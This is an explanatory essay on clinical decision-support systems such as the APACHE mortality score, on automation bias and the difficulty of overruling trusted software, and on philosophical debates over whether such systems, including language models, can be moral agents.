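# Treating decision-support systems as moral agents, and why their recommendations are hard to overrule

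## What decision-support systems do, and the APACHE example

A decision-support system is software that gives an expert a score, warning, diagnosis or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to the expert. Hospitals use these systems to find patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and armed forces to track and identify possible targets. Philosophers, psychologists and designers have long worried about how free experts are in practice to reject the software's advice. Users sometimes treat the software as a moral agent, a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who can appropriately be held responsible for them. After a system has performed well for some years, staff may also come to feel unable to refuse advice that was optional at first.

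### What goes in, what comes out, and who acts

The simplest systems take a fixed list of facts about a case and return a numerical risk score. Judges in several American states receive such scores when they decide on parole or sentencing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that judges using one of these tools did not fully understand how it calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

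An alert, by contrast, appears without anyone asking for it. The software checks data that staff already record against a threshold and interrupts when a case crosses it. Many hospitals have such an alert in their electronic record system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to send a clinician to the bedside. The absence of a warning is also a form of output, because staff may take it as good news.

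A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. It takes in whatever the user types or pastes and returns written advice, such as a likely diagnosis, some reasons and a next step, that reads much like a letter from a colleague. Nobody fixes the inputs in advance, and rewording the question can change the answer. The advice usually comes without a measured error rate for similar cases.

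To override, or overrule, a decision-support system is to decide to act against its recommendation. A user can do this only in an open loop, where a person decides whether to act on the output. In a closed loop, the output takes effect without that decision. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn's 1992 essay *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), begins with a closed loop in intensive care, where machines monitor a patient and adjust the dose of a drug by themselves. If the machines only displayed a suggested dose, the loop would be open.

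Some systems are hard to classify by how much control they leave to people. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the American Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, which gave operators ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Operators were formally able to intervene, but the short time and confusing display gave them little opportunity to do so.

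Cummings describes automation bias as the tendency to disregard contrary information, or not to look for it, once a computer has produced a solution that the user accepts as correct. It leads to two kinds of error, both of which psychologists have produced in laboratory simulations. Doctors make a commission error when they give a drug because the system wrongly recommended it, and an omission error when they miss a patient's deterioration because no alert went off.

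Under-reliance is the opposite failing, in which users ignore or reject correct advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "automation bias" for both too much trust and too little, but limiting the term to too much trust is more helpful because the two problems have different remedies. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as a user who needs the system can tell the difference.

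### Three conditions of moral responsibility

When advice turns out badly, people ask who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most analyses of moral responsibility share.

To be responsible for an outcome, a person must first have contributed to it causally, with some control over what happened. Software complicates this by adding contributors. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. A doctor who follows a wrong risk score is similarly one of several contributors, along with the people who built the score, those who tested it and the hospital that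 bought it.

The knowledge condition requires that the person could foresee and weigh the consequences. Software can help with this by revealing a pattern in thousands of records that no analyst would have found by hand, but it can also hinder it by obscuring the assumptions behind a figure so thoroughly that the user cannot judge whether the figure fits the case.

Finally, the person must have been free to act otherwise, since we don't blame people for what others forced them to do. An expert with a formal right of override appears to meet this condition automatically, even if the open loop has gradually closed and refusing the advice has become practically impossible. This matters morally because the expert is then still treated as the decision-maker, and blamed, without the freedom that would justify the blame.

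A person can meet the three conditions without feeling responsible. Cummings's phrase "moral buffer" concerns this feeling, and refers to the distance an interface puts between a person and the moral weight of an act.

### How APACHE turns measurements into a risk of death

APACHE stands for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. Its creator, the physician William Knaus, says in an interview on MDCalc's *APACHE II Score* page that the work started in the 1970s, when hospitals were sorting intensive-care patients by billing categories that had little to do with how ill they were. The early equations took so long to compute that the team would start the computer on Friday evening and collect the answer on Monday. For the second version, the developers shortened the system to fit on one side of a sheet of paper.

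*APACHE II* (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) combines 12 routine physiological measurements with the patient's age and previous health. The measurements are temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygenation, blood acidity, sodium, potassium, creatinine (a marker of kidney function), the proportion of red cells in the blood, white cell count and level of consciousness. Staff score the worst value of each from the past 24 hours, giving more points the further it is from normal. They add points for age and for serious chronic conditions such as cirrhosis or long-term dialysis. The total ranges from 0 to 71. Across 5,815 intensive care admissions in 13 hospitals, a higher total was closely associated with a higher risk of dying in hospital.

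A second step converts the total into a probability. Medical Algorithms' *Computing the predicted death rate for acutely ill patients with APACHE II* gives the equation as follows, and MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis*, which cites the 1985 paper, has the same constant and the same multiplier:

log-odds of death = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + diagnosis weight

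The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With log-odds, the equation can add up contributions, whatever their total, and still produce a probability between 0 and 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by e to the power 0.146, or about 1.16.

If a patient with a score of 25 has lung failure caused by an infection and has not had surgery, the weight for the diagnosis is 0 and the log-odds are −3.517 + 3.65 = 0.133. The odds are then e^0.133, or 1.14, and the probability is 1.14 / 2.14, or about 53 percent.

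The diagnosis can matter more than anything else in the sum. With weights from CCMDB's *APACHE II DX categories*, the same score of 25 gives very different risks:

| Reason for admission (no surgery) | Weight | Log-odds at score 25 | Risk of hospital death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in or around the brain | 0.723 | 0.856 | 70% |
| Respiratory failure from infection | 0 | 0.133 | 53% |
| Cardiogenic shock | −0.259 | −0.126 | 47% |
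| Diabetic ketoacidosis | −1.507 | −1.374 | 20% |
| Drug overdose | −3.353 | −3.220 | 4% |

A patient who has taken an overdose can have very abnormal readings on every monitor and still be very likely to live. A doctor who saw only the score of 25 could not know this.

ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* reports an area under the curve of 0.863 for the equation. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk about 86 times in 100. The developers calculated that figure on the same patients they had used to derive the system, which tends to overstate a model's performance.

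### What 53 percent means

The figure means that of 100 patients with this score and diagnosis, treated as the original patients were, about 53 would die in hospital. It does not identify which ones. George Thibault, a physician writing for an American committee on care at the end of life, gives an example in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients* (1997). If a model forecasts 50 deaths among 100 patients and exactly 50 die, the group forecast is perfect, but someone who used the model to pick out the 50 could in theory have named 50 patients who all survived.

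Arguably, nobody withdraws treatment at a predicted 53 percent risk of death, and the predictions that matter are those above 90 percent. With a diagnosis weight of 0 and no surgery, the APACHE II equation passes 90 percent at a score of 40. Thibault regards the models as least trustworthy in this range. Few patients have such scores, so the estimates rest on few cases, and the margin of error around "very high risk" may include probabilities at which a family would want to continue treatment.

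The predicted death rate for a group can also be wrong. Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues, in *Severity of illness*, applied APACHE II to the 613 patients admitted to a surgical intensive-care unit in the year from July 1987. The equation predicted that 22.9 percent would die, or about 140 patients, but only 15.7 percent did, or about 96. Perhaps the unit was very good, or perhaps its patients differed from the patients used to develop the score in ways the score does not capture. For a doctor at a bedside, this means that the 53 percent might be much too high, and the doctor cannot tell from the screen by how much.

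The number is still useful for individual patients. A patient at 53 percent is in more danger than a patient at 4 percent, and a doctor who ignored the difference would be discarding evidence. Thibault recommends treating the prediction like any other diagnostic test, as one more piece of information to consider alongside the clinical picture and the wishes of the patient and family.

### Friedman and Kahn's argument

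Friedman and Kahn thought this modest use of the score, as a consultation tool, was unstable. They start from the extreme case, in which APACHE is a closed-loop system that determines when life support should end and then switches it off. The system would appear to the family and the staff to be a purposeful decision-maker, and the staff could numb themselves to a decision about ending a life. Friedman and Kahn hold that both effects distort the truth, because they think only the humans involved are moral agents.

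Nobody was proposing to let a computer dictate when to withdraw treatment. Friedman and Kahn quote researchers who had tested a computer model for use in these decisions and who insisted that "Computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions", since many factors besides physiological data bear on them. With a consultation system, a person hears the recommendation and may decline it, so both distortions seem to disappear.

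The argument is that an open-loop system becomes, in effect, a closed one through steps that each look reasonable, even though the software doesn't change and physicians keep the right to override it. The staff use the system, see that it performs well, and come to trust it. As trust spreads, its recommendations gain authority in the wider medical community, and acting on them more or less automatically becomes normal practice. Even an experienced physician then finds a recommendation hard to challenge, because doing so means challenging all the colleagues who accept it.

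The argument depends on private trust in a system becoming a shared norm. A doctor who merely trusts a tool can stop trusting it when a patient does not fit, but a doctor who departs from a norm has to justify the exception to other people, and explain it again if the patient then dies. The system's good performance drives this shift, so the argument does not require the staff to be lazy or credulous, or the system to be wrong.

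This is also the argument's weakness. If the system has earned its authority by being right more often than the staff, reluctance to challenge it may be sensible. A medical community also makes sterile technique hard to challenge, and for good reason. Friedman and Kahn give no test for telling deserved authority from undeserved authority, but they do show that a formal right to overrule the system is poor evidence that anyone can use it.

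The passage is a forecast, not a report of events Friedman and Kahn had observed in a hospital. They write that APACHE was "not yet used clinically" for this purpose, and they introduce the sequence of events with "Let us imagine".

### What became of APACHE

Friedman and Kahn describe APACHE as a model that determines when to withdraw life support, but this confuses APACHE II with a separate program built on top of it in Riyadh. APACHE II yields a severity score and a risk of death. The study they quote, *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis* (Chang, Jacobs and Lee, 1988), concerned the Riyadh program. Chang, Jacobs and Lee scored 310 consecutive patients every day and corrected the scores for the number and duration of failing organs. The program looked for a trend that would mark a patient as certain to die.

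In *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (1989), the work Friedman and Kahn drew on, Chang and colleagues asked two clinicians and the unit's nurses to judge each patient daily as "will die" or "outcome unknown". Between 7.7 and 16.7 percent of the humans' predictions of death were false, while the program made no false predictions. Nobody acted on any of the predictions during the study. *Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU* reports a larger test on 831 patients whose doctors did not see the program's output. The program predicted 109 of the 290 deaths, again with no false predictions of death. A record like this would be expected to start the sequence Friedman and Kahn describe, but zero errors in 109 predictions is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent.

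*The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis* (1992) reports another hospital's test of the program on its own records, which covered 1,155 patients, of whom 209 died. The program correctly predicted 14.8 percent of the deaths, about 31 people. It also wrongly predicted death for three patients who survived, roughly one in eleven of those it marked as certain to die. The researchers suspected that a change in the unit's antibiotic policy had made the program less accurate, and they were unwilling to recommend it for general use.

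APACHE moved towards decisions about individual patients. In the 1990s its makers sold it as a decision-support package that predicted mortality, length of stay and resource use, as a former employee recalls in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?* The developers of APACHE III, the next version, proposed using it directly to help decide when to withdraw life support from a particular patient. Teres (1993), who had helped to build a competing score, thought this deserved scepticism and did not exempt that score from the criticism in *Trends from the United States with end of life decisions*.

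Teres also points to a study of withdrawal decisions in which patients' APACHE scores were not markedly raised when doctors recommended stopping treatment. The doctors were going by conditions such as widespread cancer or long-running sepsis, whereas the scores depended partly on measurements that intensive treatment had been pulling back towards normal.

Later assessments remained unenthusiastic. Glance and colleagues modelled the cost-effectiveness of withdrawing life support when predicted risk exceeded 90 percent. Relias Media's *Objectives on life-support withdrawal are unreliable* quotes them as calling such use of scores "extremely controversial" and APACHE III only slightly better than a physician's judgement. HospiMedica's *Making care decisions for ICU patients* reports that researchers at the Mayo Clinic found APACHE III more than five times too pessimistic about a group of extremely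 ill patients.

Most doctors did not defer to the APACHE score because they never calculated it. In *Hippocrates in the ICU*, Rubenfeld calls it "the rare clinician indeed" who works out a score before talking to a family about the end of life; the models were used mainly for research and quality control. Rubenfeld also reports a survey in which Cook and colleagues gave intensive-care clinicians written cases, each with an APACHE prediction of survival. Even with the prediction, the clinicians disagreed about treatment, and in many of the cases equal numbers chose options at opposite ends of the range from comfort care to full aggressive treatment.

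SUPPORT, a large randomized trial, provides further evidence of this. Its investigators gave half of the patients, along with their families and doctors, detailed prognoses from a comparable model, and trained nurses discussed the figures with the families. Rubenfeld reports that this had no measurable effect on when doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders, how long patients spent in pain or in undesirable states, or the cost of care.

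On the available evidence, the forecast did not come true for APACHE. This does not refute the argument, which concerns what happens after a community has used a system for years and seen it do well. The clinicians in Cook's survey were reading a number on a page and had no shared experience of using the system. SUPPORT is harder to discount because doctors received prognoses for their own patients, but those predictions also came from outside the ward's routine. The survey and the trial show that coming from a computer gives a prediction little authority, but they do not test whether predictions gain authority as people use the system.

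Knaus's team had hoped for a system that would collect data automatically and help with critical decisions as a patient's condition changed. In the MDCalc interview, Knaus calls the lack of progress "extraordinarily disappointing" and blames hospital information systems that could not exchange data. His explanation has little to do with doctors resisting machines. APACHE IV, the most capable version, is used far less than the 1985 version, which fits on a sheet of paper. For most of APACHE's history, then, someone had to decide to look up the points and add them up before the score could influence anyone, a step that an alert inside the hospital's own record system doesn't require.

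## Whether a decision-support system can be a moral agent

Friedman and Kahn's complaint about staff who treat APACHE as a decision-maker depends on their premise that only humans are moral agents. If some software were a moral agent, a nurse who blamed it for a death might be right. Philosophers have mostly argued about this premise with robots and chess computers in mind, so this section applies each position to systems a hospital might use.

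The patient in the APACHE example has lung failure from an infection and a score of 25. Two systems assess the case. The first, the APACHE II equation, returns a 53 percent risk of death. The second is a language model into which the doctor has pasted the patient's notes. It returns a page recommending another week on the ventilator, for reasons that include improving blood results and a remark the patient once made to a daughter about wanting every chance.

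### Behaviour as the test of agency

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, first published in 1997), the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Dennett gives the machine the credit because its designers did not find the winning moves. He does not hold it morally responsible, since a chess program has no opportunity to do anything blameworthy.

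Responsibility would also require higher-order intentionality, the capacity to have beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Dennett considers this necessary but says a moral agent must also have some understanding of human life and be able to be persuaded by evidence and argument. It doesn't need to feel guilt, since the law also convicts cold-blooded murderers.

APACHE II is not an intentional system in any useful sense, because adding up the points is a quicker way to predict the 53 percent than supposing that the equation is worried about the patient. The language model's reply, however, is easiest to predict by asking what a well-read adviser would recommend. Dennett also points out that Deep Blue could not converse about the themes in its own play. A language model can produce a criticism of its first recommendation, state a degree of confidence and revise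 the advice. Some of the evidence that Dennett used to exclude the machines of the 1990s therefore does not apply to language models. They still do not clearly meet his condition, because a program can produce text about a belief without having the belief.

Openness to reasons is easier to check. The doctor can add a new scan and see whether the recommendation changes, then reword the original question without adding information and see whether that changes it too. If rewording changes the recommendation as readily as the scan does, the model is not responding to reasons in the way Dennett requires.

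In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define an agent without asking whether it has a mind. An agent must be able to change state in response to a stimulus (interactive), change state without one (autonomous), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptable). Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. Floridi and Sanders then set a moral threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

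Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is accountable for the good or evil it causes, but responsible only if it also has the right intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare such agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and a badly trained dog can destroy property, and owners correct the dog without holding it morally responsible. People could likewise modify or delete software that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders hope this approach will relieve the pressure to find a guilty human no matter what.

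APACHE II fails two of the three tests. It does nothing until somebody enters the measurements, and its coefficients are the ones its developers chose in 1985. The language model is harder to place. It also waits for input if it answers a single question, but if it works through a long task it changes state many times without further input. Its trained parameters usually stay fixed during use, although what the doctor types early in a conversation affects later replies. Whether it is adaptable therefore depends on whether one describes the conversation or the parameters, and a hospital investigating a death could get either answer by choosing the description. The practical remedy doesn't depend on the answer, because a hospital can recalibrate APACHE without first deciding that it is an agent.

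In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins builds on this approach with three conditions of his own. Nobody else may directly control the robot while it works. Its behaviour must look so deliberate that observers have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also make sense to them only if they suppose that it has a duty to someone. The robot only has to appear to have intentions and beliefs. Sullins's example is a robot that carries out all the duties of a human nurse and understands its responsibility to the patient.

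The APACHE equation runs without anyone steering it, but nobody needs to mention intentions or duties to explain its result. The language model's page about the ventilator reads like the work of someone with a duty to the patient, but its training on the writing of people who had such duties could also explain this. The model therefore fails the duty condition if "only" is read strictly. It may pass on a looser reading, but that makes the condition too easy to meet, since language models are very good at imitating the prose of a concerned professional. Sullins warns against employing machines that fall short of the robot nurse as if they were full moral agents. He compares them to guard dogs, whose owners and handlers deserve most of the praise or blame.

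### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed a classification that distinguishes kinds of agents and does not reserve the word "agent" for responsible beings. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) restates it and explicitly allows for computers that only give ethical advice. The bedside counterparts in the last column are additions to his examples.

| Kind of agent | What it requires | Moor's example | Bedside counterpart |
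|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact | Its actions have good or bad consequences | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | The APACHE II equation |
| Implicit | Its design includes ethical considerations, usually safety | A cockpit warning that the ground is near | A sepsis alert |
| Explicit | It identifies ethical information and resolves conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots | Possibly the language model |
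| Full | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | The doctor |

In 2009 Moor regarded explicit ethical agents as futuristic, and thought a lack of common sense was probably the most serious obstacle. That obstacle has shrunk, since a language model can pick out the patient's remark to the daughter as relevant and weigh it against the discomfort of another week on a ventilator, although nobody programmed a rule about either.

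*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates this ability from moral agency, which it defines as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. It also denies that current models have moral competence in a strong sense that includes motivation and concern for others. Researchers can test how well a model handles morally relevant information without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

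### Makers, programming and freedom

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents in a sense that would make them morally responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds a familiar division in the literature. Some writers think a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be enough for moral agency, while sceptics require consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons.

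Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers are not moral agents. She takes five conditions for action from the philosophy of action: the agent has mental states, including an intending to act; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause the behaviour; the behaviour has an effect in the world; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Computers can meet all of these except the first, because they have no intendings that arise from freedom.

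Johnson argues that computers are not morally neutral. Software, unlike a falling rock, has a purpose, and its makers' intentions remain in how it works. Users add their own intentions when they use it. She would therefore evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. This helps in investigating a bad decision made with APACHE II, because blaming the equation would miss the choices people made. The developers chose which patients to base the equation on, the hospital chose to use the score, and the doctor chose to treat a group's death rate as one patient's prospects.

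The designers' intentions are harder to find in the language model's advice, since they may never have thought about ventilators. Johnson answers that computers will remain products of human decisions no matter how independently they come to behave. This is true, but children are also products of human decisions, and they grow up to be moral agents. Her case therefore depends on the claim that computers lack freedom, which she takes from the traditional account of agency and does not try to prove.

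According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that a computer's capacities result from engineering and programming, and that this origin undermines the autonomy moral agency requires. Sullins discusses a similar argument by Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe or to drop it, with dropping it representing a wrong act. The program determined which PERI did, and adding a random element would have made the robot unpredictable but not free. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry also shape human decisions, so the argument would rule out humans as moral agents too.

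The reply works if the objection is that an agent's capacities can't come from outside it. It is weaker against the narrower objection that a developer has more control over a model than any parent or teacher has over a child. A developer can choose a model's dispositions, dislike the result and train a replacement. This objection still applies to language models, because although their developers have less precise control when they use examples and feedback instead of writing each rule, they still decide what counts as success.

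Language models usually produce text by drawing each next piece at random from weighted possibilities, so the same patient notes can yield a different recommendation on a second attempt. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this variation is not choice, and that the model is not committed to what it outputs. A doctor who recommended a ventilator on Monday has to defend or withdraw that advice on Tuesday, whereas a model in a new conversation may have no record of having given it.

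Keshet also argues, less convincingly, that reasons do not guide the outputs, since learned probabilities fully characterise how the model operates. A complete account of the cells in a doctor's brain might not mention reasons either, but we would not conclude that the doctor had none. Keshet rejects Dennett's approach as a reply to this argument, but a mechanical explanation doesn't by itself rule out an explanation in terms of reasons.

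### Whether an agent must be able to feel

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, raises another objection, which would apply even to a machine that nobody had programmed. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray a friend without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone takes some experience of pain. Algorithms resemble moral zombies in the limited tasks they perform. They are not sentient, meaning that they cannot feel pleasure or pain, so they cannot value anything or act for moral reasons.

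Véliz doubts that rules can make up for this. A programmer might use "do not make people cry" as a stand-in for "do not make people suffer", and the program would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception, but new cases would keep arising that no exception covered. The example is weaker against a language model, which can usually recognise that a vaccination is justified even if it makes a child cry. But Véliz's main premise doesn't depend on such mistakes. On her account, even a model that wrote perfectly about breathlessness would be repeating what others had learned by being breathless.

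Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity without consciousness could have each of the four capacities that demanding accounts of moral agency require: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. Similarly, an entity that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that a zombie (a being that behaves like a person but isn't conscious) would be responsible for harming someone if it explained why the harm was wrong and offered compensation.

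Véliz can answer that the person who has never been a refugee has at least felt fear and loss. Semler asks why a little experience should be enough to understand all of morality when detailed knowledge is not. Semler concedes that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so the case is partly speculative. Still, it shows that "the software is not a moral agent" does not follow from "the software feels nothing" without a further argument. It does not show that any current product is a moral agent, and Semler says that simple chatbots still do not qualify. The case also applies to Friedman and Kahn's premise, since Semler lists them among the writers who think that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states.

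Véliz also argues, on practical grounds, that if people blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and audited them will escape blame and become more reckless. Punishing the algorithm would be only for show, since it has no freedom or comfort that it values and could lose. This is a good reason to be careful about whom to blame, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent is impossible.

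According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bryson (2018) defines a moral agent as whatever a society deems responsible for its actions. Under this definition, no discovery about how a language model works internally could settle whether it is a moral agent. A society could decide to treat it as one, perhaps to simplify working out who is responsible for what. Bryson thinks people may well be able to build machines with the relevant capacities, but she sees no coherent reason to create artefacts that compete with humans for moral standing.

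### Which decisions computers should never make

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, assumes that the computers he discusses are not persons and bear no moral responsibility, and asks what people should let them decide. He thinks they can make decisions in the full sense. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, examined the available moves, evaluated the resulting positions and selected a move, as a human player does. Moor thinks the objection that people merely use the computer to decide confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Voters give a president the power to decide, but the president still makes the decisions.

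Moor treats how well a computer decides as an empirical question, and the right evidence depends on the decision. If the standards are clear and each decision turns out right or wrong, the computer's record matters most, just as a gambler who keeps picking winning horses needs no theory. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy and experts disagree about which answer is correct. Moor's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases. Physicians could also ask the program how it had reached a conclusion.

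The mortality score belongs near the clear end, because a hospital can compare predicted deaths with actual deaths. The language model's recommendation of another week on the ventilator is much closer to the fuzzy end, so Moor would have the doctor look at the reasons for it. MYCIN's explanations cited the rules that had produced its advice, but the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also notes that models can respond from several incompatible moral perspectives. If the doctor asks for the case for stopping treatment, the same model may produce an equally persuasive one. A good justification is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it was in 1979, and the doctor needs to know how patients fared when others followed such advice.

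Moor rejects three seemingly obvious rules for limiting computers' decisions. The first would bar computers from any decision that people want to make, but a program that diagnosed much better than doctors could save many lives. The second would bar them from any decision that people make more competently, but some of that work is too dangerous or tedious to impose on anyone. The third would require that humans always be able to override computers. Moor thinks there would be a persuasive case for removing the override if computers drove cars far more safely than people did and accidents soared whenever people intervened.

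Moor argues that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People use computers to serve these goals and values, and have no more basic standard for judging whether to change them. Moor expected this limit to leave computers plenty to do, since people rarely revise their basic values.

Moor's limit, which reserves priorities among basic goals for people, excludes more in intensive care than he suggests. His basic goals include prolonging life and reducing suffering, which often conflict at the end of life. When doctors use the APACHE score, they still have to rank these goals with the patient and family, although a rule to stop treatment when the predicted risk of death exceeds 90 percent would build in a ranking. A language model cannot recommend another week on the ventilator without giving some weight to each goal. The recommendation respects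 Moor's limit if that weight came from what the patient wanted. If it came from the model's training, the software has set a priority that Moor reserved for people, and the doctor may not notice because it is presented as medical advice.

### What an answer would change for the clinician

A doctor can't dismiss advice just because its source is not a moral agent. Moor's argument for taking the override away from drivers is based on accident rates, and would be equally strong if the computer had no mind. A doctor needs to know how often APACHE or the language model is right about patients like the one being treated.

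Even if the language model were an agent, that would not excuse the doctor who followed it. The doctor would be like someone taking a colleague's advice. A specialist who gives careless advice deserves blame, and so may the doctor who acts on it without looking at the patient, because blaming one does not reduce the blame the other deserves. Sullins, who is among the most willing to call machines agents, places them in a community of agents that includes their programmers, builders and users.

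Anyone claiming that the doctor's duty had lapsed would have to argue separately that the doctor could not have known the advice was bad, that the doctor could not have refused it, or that the hospital had legitimately given the duty to someone else. Moor thinks that people who hand a decision to a computer remain responsible for asking how its competence has been demonstrated and why it should make the decision instead of a person. He expected economic incentives to discourage them from asking.

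## Why users treat the system as an agent

People who work with software often say that "the computer decided", whatever philosophers conclude about moral agency. The phrase can be a statement of belief, a figure of speech or an excuse. Separating four things a user might attribute to a system helps to show which it is.

Suppose a sepsis alert never goes off, the staff take the silence as good news, and the patient dies. A nurse on the ward might think that the alert:

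- caused the death, because the patient would probably have lived if it had gone off
- decided that the patient did not have sepsis
- intended something, such as sparing the staff a false alarm
- deserves blame for the death

Causing harm, making a decision, intending harm and being blamed are different things, so a survey in which most people say that computers make decisions is no evidence that most people blame computers. A blocked oxygen valve can cause a death without deciding anything. A chess computer selects a move, which Moor counts as deciding, but a player can accept that without thinking that the computer wants to humiliate anyone. People blame a nurse who forgets a dose, even though the nurse didn't intend any harm.

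### Friedman and Millett's interviews

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) asked whether people who blame a computer mean it or are only borrowing moral language. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a research university in California for an hour and a half each. They had wanted equal numbers of men and women, but too few women were enrolled. Such students are presumably among the people least likely to mistake a program for a person.

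Even so, 79 percent said that computers can make decisions, 45 percent said that computers can have intentions, and 41 percent said both. Altogether, 83 percent attributed at least one of these capacities to computers.

The students largely agreed about how computers work, and their disagreement was mostly about the word "decision". Nearly all of them, whether or not they thought computers make decisions, pointed out that computers follow fixed rules or lack free will. One called the result "a decision but not an open-ended one", while another said that the programmer had already made the decision. Everyone who said computers make decisions added that these differ from human ones.

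Students who denied that the system had intentions could often give a reason, such as its lack of consciousness, emotions or a soul. Those who thought it did have intentions gave only vague answers, even though the interviewers pressed both groups equally hard. The 45 percent who said yes may therefore include people who had never thought about the question before.

The students then judged two accidents. In one, a computer system that administers radiation treatment makes an error and overdoses a cancer patient. In the other, a system that rates job seekers makes an error and rejects a qualified worker. Each story had three versions: the system ran without human involvement, a person with little authority or expertise operated it (for example, a hospital orderly), or an expert with authority oversaw it (for example, the attending physician).

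On average 21 percent of the students, or about six people, consistently blamed the computer. Neither the type of accident nor the level of human involvement made a significant difference. But with so few students blaming the computer, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that putting a physician in charge has no effect on whether people blame the computer.

When the students blamed the computer, 96 percent of their justifications referred to its part in the chain of events that led to the harm. When they blamed the designer, the operator or the administrators, 80 percent of the justifications referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Hardly anyone accused the computer of carelessness, so most of the students who blamed it may have meant only that it was one of the causes, as a faulty valve could be.

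Friedman and Millett go further and conclude that even some computer-literate people hold the technology partly responsible. They recommend that designers use the system itself to make clear that a human being is responsible for the consequences of using it. That advice is reasonable even if people who blame the computer are only naming the nearest cause, since they may never ask who was negligent.

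Students also excused computers and people for different reasons. When they did not blame the computer, they almost always said that it lacked some quality an agent needs, a reason they never gave for a person. They excused people for doing what one could reasonably expect (55 percent of justifications) or for deferring to an authority (41 percent), perhaps out of habit or because the authority knew more. A doctor who had followed a well-regarded system could say that he had deferred to an authority without believing that the system was an agent.

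### Cues that make software look like an agent

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began a series of experiments on how people treat computers as social actors. In some, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer collected the ratings than when a different one did, much as people are politer about a colleague to the colleague's face. The participants denied that they would do this, so social behaviour towards a machine is poor evidence of what someone believes about it.

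Machines can also look alive when people cannot see what is driving them. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots of highly automated airliners, whose flight computers can change modes because of an instruction the crew entered much earlier. The aircraft levels off or starts to climb, the display gives little explanation, and the pilots ask "What is it doing?" Psychologists call the impression that something moves of its own accord perceived animacy. A hospital alert can create a mild version of this impression when it interrupts a nurse with a coloured banner that doesn't show which reading triggered it.

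Language is a powerful cue. For most of history, only people could reply fluently and to the point, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore infer a mind wherever they find fluent, responsive language. Designers can strengthen this impression on purpose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists names, voices, conversational turn-taking, emotional language and first-person self-reference among the cues they add. "I recommend another week on the ventilator" contains no more medical information than "Recommendation: another week on the ventilator", but it sounds as though it comes from someone who could be asked to defend it. The role that designers give a model also matters, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds displayed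 reasoning to the list of cues.

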